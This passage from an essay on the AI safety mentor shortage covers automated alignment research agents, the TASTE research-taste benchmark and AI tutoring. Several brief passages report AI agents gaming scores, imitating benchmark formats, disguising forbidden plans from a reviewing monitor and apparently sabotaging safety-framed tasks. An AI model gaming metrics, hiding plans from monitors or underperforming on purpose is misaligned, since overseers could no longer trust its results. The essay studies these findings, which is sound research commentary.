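But the mistake, if it was one, cost surprisingly little money in labelling. At $200 to $400 per million, labelling all 50 million items on Neuronpedia would cost $10,000 to $20,000, and scoring them by fuzzing would cost about $340,000. A single sequencing centre spent far more in a year. The work mainly used up the time of skilled researchers, who spent years improving autoencoders, and their time is the field's scarcest resource.

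Much of the labelling process has also stayed the same, even though the parts being labelled have changed. Goodfire's agents collect passages that activate a neuron, write a description and test it on new text, as EleutherAI's pipeline did for features. Neuronpedia has kept adding other kinds of parts. In June 2026, its publication *The Residual Stream* announced a tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, across 37 models.

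### Who builds, who labels and who decides

Building the tools suits people from outside the field. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, had been an engineer at Apple and had founded a privacy company. In the funding application *Neuronpedia*, he told a questioner that he was "by no means an expert in mechanistic interpretability". An experienced engineer can do most of the job with little supervision, because anyone can check whether a search works or a graph loads.

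Mass labelling, on the other hand, offers newcomers almost nothing to do. OpenAI hired contractors in 2023 to write and rate labels, mainly to compare with GPT-4's. If a person took five minutes over each label, 50 million would take about 2,100 working years. Researchers automated the work with language models before anyone had to hire that many people, so the field never recruited the equivalent of the school leavers who worked at the genome centres. Small human samples are still useful for calibration, and there is room for more of them, because EleutherAI's finding that machine labels were about as good as human ones rested on one person labelling 35 features.

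Deciding what counts as an explanation is still research. This includes thinking to use the untrained network as a control, suspecting that a good score is due to question marks, and asking what a neuron adds rather than what makes it fire. Junior people have done some of this work, but with mentors. The two researchers who found that autoencoders did worse than simple methods were in a MATS group led by Neel Nanda, a member of the Google DeepMind team, and Shone worked on the neuron studies as an Anthropic fellow.

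Mass labelling can make these apprentices more productive, since a student can now test an idea about a thousand neurons in the time it once took to examine a few by hand. It also makes it easier to produce a thousand results before checking whether the method would give the same results on an untrained network. A mentor can teach a student to run that control first, and a tool builder can make it the default.

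## AI agents as the production workforce

Gertrude Blanch's worksheets left her clerks so little to decide that an electronic computer could have followed them, and electronic computers eventually took over the work. AI agents can work from much looser instructions because they can fill in details that Blanch would have had to write down.

Routinizing AI safety research to make room for newcomers may end up preparing the work for AI agents instead. Before people with little training can take over a task, experts have to write a specification, separate the steps and find an easy way to check the results. Agents need the same preparation. At the genome centres, people did the routine steps for years before robots took over many of them. In AI safety, language models labelled millions of model parts and began to generate tests of behaviour before anyone had hired a large staff for either job.

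A person could still be the better choice if an agent's mistakes are expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technician does a task in an hour for $30 and an agent does it for $4. Both need the same check, and each failure takes an expert two hours to sort out. If the expert is paid $150 an hour, a failure costs $300, so the agent is cheaper as long as its failure rate is less than 26/300, or about nine percentage points, above the technician's. But an expert's hour is worth more than the wage to a field that can't get more experts. If that hour is valued at $600, the margin falls to about two points, so careful people are worth more where experts are scarce.

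### Ten faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a research task whose results could be checked unusually well. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten alignment failures that other researchers had already studied widely and built benchmarks for.

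| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model treated |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
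| Deception | Contradicts what it knows when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
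| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it saw any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

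On each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that failed to improve the result on even one benchmark would score zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

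The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. When Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the improvement persisted. The trained models also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses AI models to stage and score conversations.

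A separate trial was closer to what an AI company might do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct the same ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's score on Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was directly trying to improve that score, while Anthropic's training had many other aims.

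### One attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write down a method, which Chen's team then implemented. This produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human idea.

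The rules heavily favoured the agents, though. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, a problem a researcher might well fix on a second try. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

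Cost is a stronger argument for agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, and eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors that trained the small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour including training, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. At that rate, 150 attempts over 240 agent-hours would cost about $5,300, or $35 each, less than it would cost to have a student try out a method.

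Advice about methods didn't help the agents, which may be the most striking finding for a field short of mentors. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had already told both groups which failure to correct and how to measure success, and both groups read the same survey of human research. The experiment therefore tested whether agents need advice on how to reach a goal, but didn't test whether they can choose a worthwhile one.

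A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from this cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

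The work was possible because each failure could already be measured. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and one that appears only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to test than half an hour of training allows. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fairly describes what the agents achieved.

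### Choosing between 92 pairs of proposals

Most of the judgement that employers want from senior researchers has no benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to create one for a small part of that judgement, telling which of two research proposals is better.

The starting material was 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

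For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched that choice 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

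With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. There is some reason to think Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Most of the other models showed no such improvement.

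Some of the models' mistakes may be fairly easy to correct. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, much worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

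Research taste does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar mismatch in ordinary use, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted.

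### How far can anyone trust the experts' labels?

Before the discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This makes it hard to treat their opinions as the correct answers.

A simple model gives an idea of how reliable one researcher is. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

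agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

On this model, agreement of 53% corresponds to q = 0.62, so a single researcher's first opinion is right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 77% corresponds to q = 0.87, so 13% of the labels in the final test are wrong, and even a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, which by the same reasoning means it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

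The model assumes that there is always a right answer, which may be too generous. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But sensible people could argue for a long time about the 23% that came from different expectations about, for instance, how well a technique would generalize, and the 21% that came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

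Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with ten people and can't show whether they were right. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because they could train the model and see what happened. Carrying out 50 proposals modelled on four-month fellowship projects would take one person nearly 17 years. *TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark, instead ranks papers by how fast they gather citations. This avoids asking experts for labels, but a paper can gather citations quickly even if it is wrong.

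The comparison with people is also less fair than it seems. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to each other. One author agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

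These results also slightly weaken the case for mentors. Adam Gleave argued for apprenticeship on the grounds that an experienced mentor should see at once how promising an idea is. Ten researchers given a few minutes each mostly could not agree. However, some of them had been in the field for only six months, and Baig and colleagues had already discarded the weaker proposals. A mentor may be very good at spotting a hopeless idea but much worse at ranking two decent ones, and a beginner's ideas probably include more hopeless ones.

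### Who gains from AI tools

Agents that can do an Iterator's experiments may help experienced people more than beginners, even though beginners have the most to learn. In late 2025, employers told MATS that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Senior engineers noticed when the code was badly designed and told the AI how to fix it, while juniors tended to accept whatever it produced and ended up with tangled programs that somebody had to rewrite.

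The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose a direction, exercise judgement and manage AI systems. MATS calls this the "Automation Paradox", because tools that make the work easier raise the standard newcomers must meet. Teichman commented that AI companies admit automation will largely replace an Iterator's skills in a few years.

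These are employers' impressions from a year ago, and nobody measured how much more the senior engineers produced. Later evidence is mostly consistent with them. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) reports that OpenAI has assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as equivalent to giving each of its researchers an extra research engineer, relative to 2024. Such an assistant immediately helps researchers who already have good ideas, but people applying for research engineer jobs now have to compete with it.

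Agents can't yet replace staff altogether. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. But a model can reduce the number of openings without doing a whole job, because an employer may hire one junior instead of two if the model does half of their work.

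Mentors who took on students also used to lose some time but get experiments run in return. If an agent runs the same experiments for a few dollars an hour, a mentor has less reason to take on a student. At the sequencing centre that Andrew Bartlett studied, production staff could once become finishers, but automation closed that route. In AI safety, agents could eliminate junior jobs before many people have had a chance to train in them.

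### An AI as a mentor

The same models could also teach. A newcomer can ask one to explain a paper, find a bug or criticize an experimental plan at any hour and as often as needed, without taking up a senior researcher's time. Collins found, though, that physicists trying to build a laser needed help from someone who had already built one, and an AI that has only read the literature lacks that experience. This matters less in AI research, because an agent can run the experiment itself and find out which details matter.

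Nobody seems to have published a good study of whether newcomers to AI safety become better researchers by learning from an AI. The evidence is indirect and suggests that AI can replace some of what a mentor does. Chen and colleagues' agents were good at turning a goal into a method and getting it to work. *TASTE* gives little reason to rely on a model to tell a student which project is worth four months of work. The juniors whom employers described to MATS also illustrate the risk that a student who accepts an AI's answers without questioning them may finish the project and learn very little.

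The growth formula gives a rough estimate of how AI tutors could affect the field's growth. In the original example, each mentor has three juniors, 30% of juniors become mentors, and the field grows by 25% a year. If AI tutors answer enough routine questions for each mentor to take 4.5 juniors, and the juniors are as well trained as before, growth rises to 40%. If reliance on AI also halves the share of juniors who become mentors, to 15%, growth falls to 17.5%. With 4.5 juniors per mentor, the field grows faster than in the original example as long as that share stays above 20%.

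AI could help more by shortening the wait for results. Research taste presumably comes from having many ideas and finding out which were wrong. If each idea takes six months to test, a student gets two results a year, but Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 methods in two days. A student who had to predict each result before seeing it might learn quickly, at least about questions that can be tested on a benchmark. If this cut training from three years to two with everything else unchanged, the field would again grow by 40% a year.

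An AI tutor also can't do the other thing newcomers need from a mentor, which is to vouch for them.

### Does the shortage end, or move?

If agents do the junior work, nobody has to supervise juniors. In one sense that would end the mentor shortage, and some evidence supports this. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed no mentor once it had started. Fable 5 judged proposals better when it had longer to think, and human judges are a low standard to match, since they mostly agreed with each other only after a discussion. Writing specifications may not stay a human job either. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test, which agents could then use to correct the failure.

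But people still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, is enthusiastic about handing agents every task with a metric to improve, but expects people to keep choosing the metrics. Choosing metrics and judging results well is difficult even for a specialist. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run that looked reasonably successful, in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In another run, the agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the metric could no longer guide them.

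An agent can also satisfy a specification that is wrong. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues cited airliners in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its designers had specified. Engineers could have tested those autopilots for years without finding the fault, which lay in how pilots understood them. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish unnoticed mistakes like this from a failure to find any solution, which people would notice.

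Some agents may need closer supervision than a technician would. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer tasks when the tasks were presented as safety research, according to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026).

The expert time needed depends on how much of the output experts have to read. At ten minutes each, the short papers describing the agents' 1,601 methods would take one person nearly seven working weeks to read. Reading only the ten winners would take less than two hours, but would reveal little about what the agents did in the other runs.

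Suppose a project once took an expert 40 hours to specify, 120 to supervise and 40 to judge. With 1,800 hours a year, the expert could manage nine projects. If agents remove all the supervision, the number rises to 22. If they also produce so much output that judging it takes twice as long, the number is 15. The expert completes more projects in either case, but the expert's time is still the limit, and faster or cheaper agents would not raise the number further.

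For the next few years, the shortage therefore seems more likely to shift from people who can supervise research to people who can specify and judge it than to end. How much that shift helps depends on whether specifying and judging are easier to learn than supervising. They might be, since Chen and Baig both did their studies as fellows at Anthropic, working with more senior colleagues. One helped build a system that kept agents honest, and the other worked out how to get usable answers from experts who disagreed. Neither task came with a specification, so there was still a role for an apprentice.
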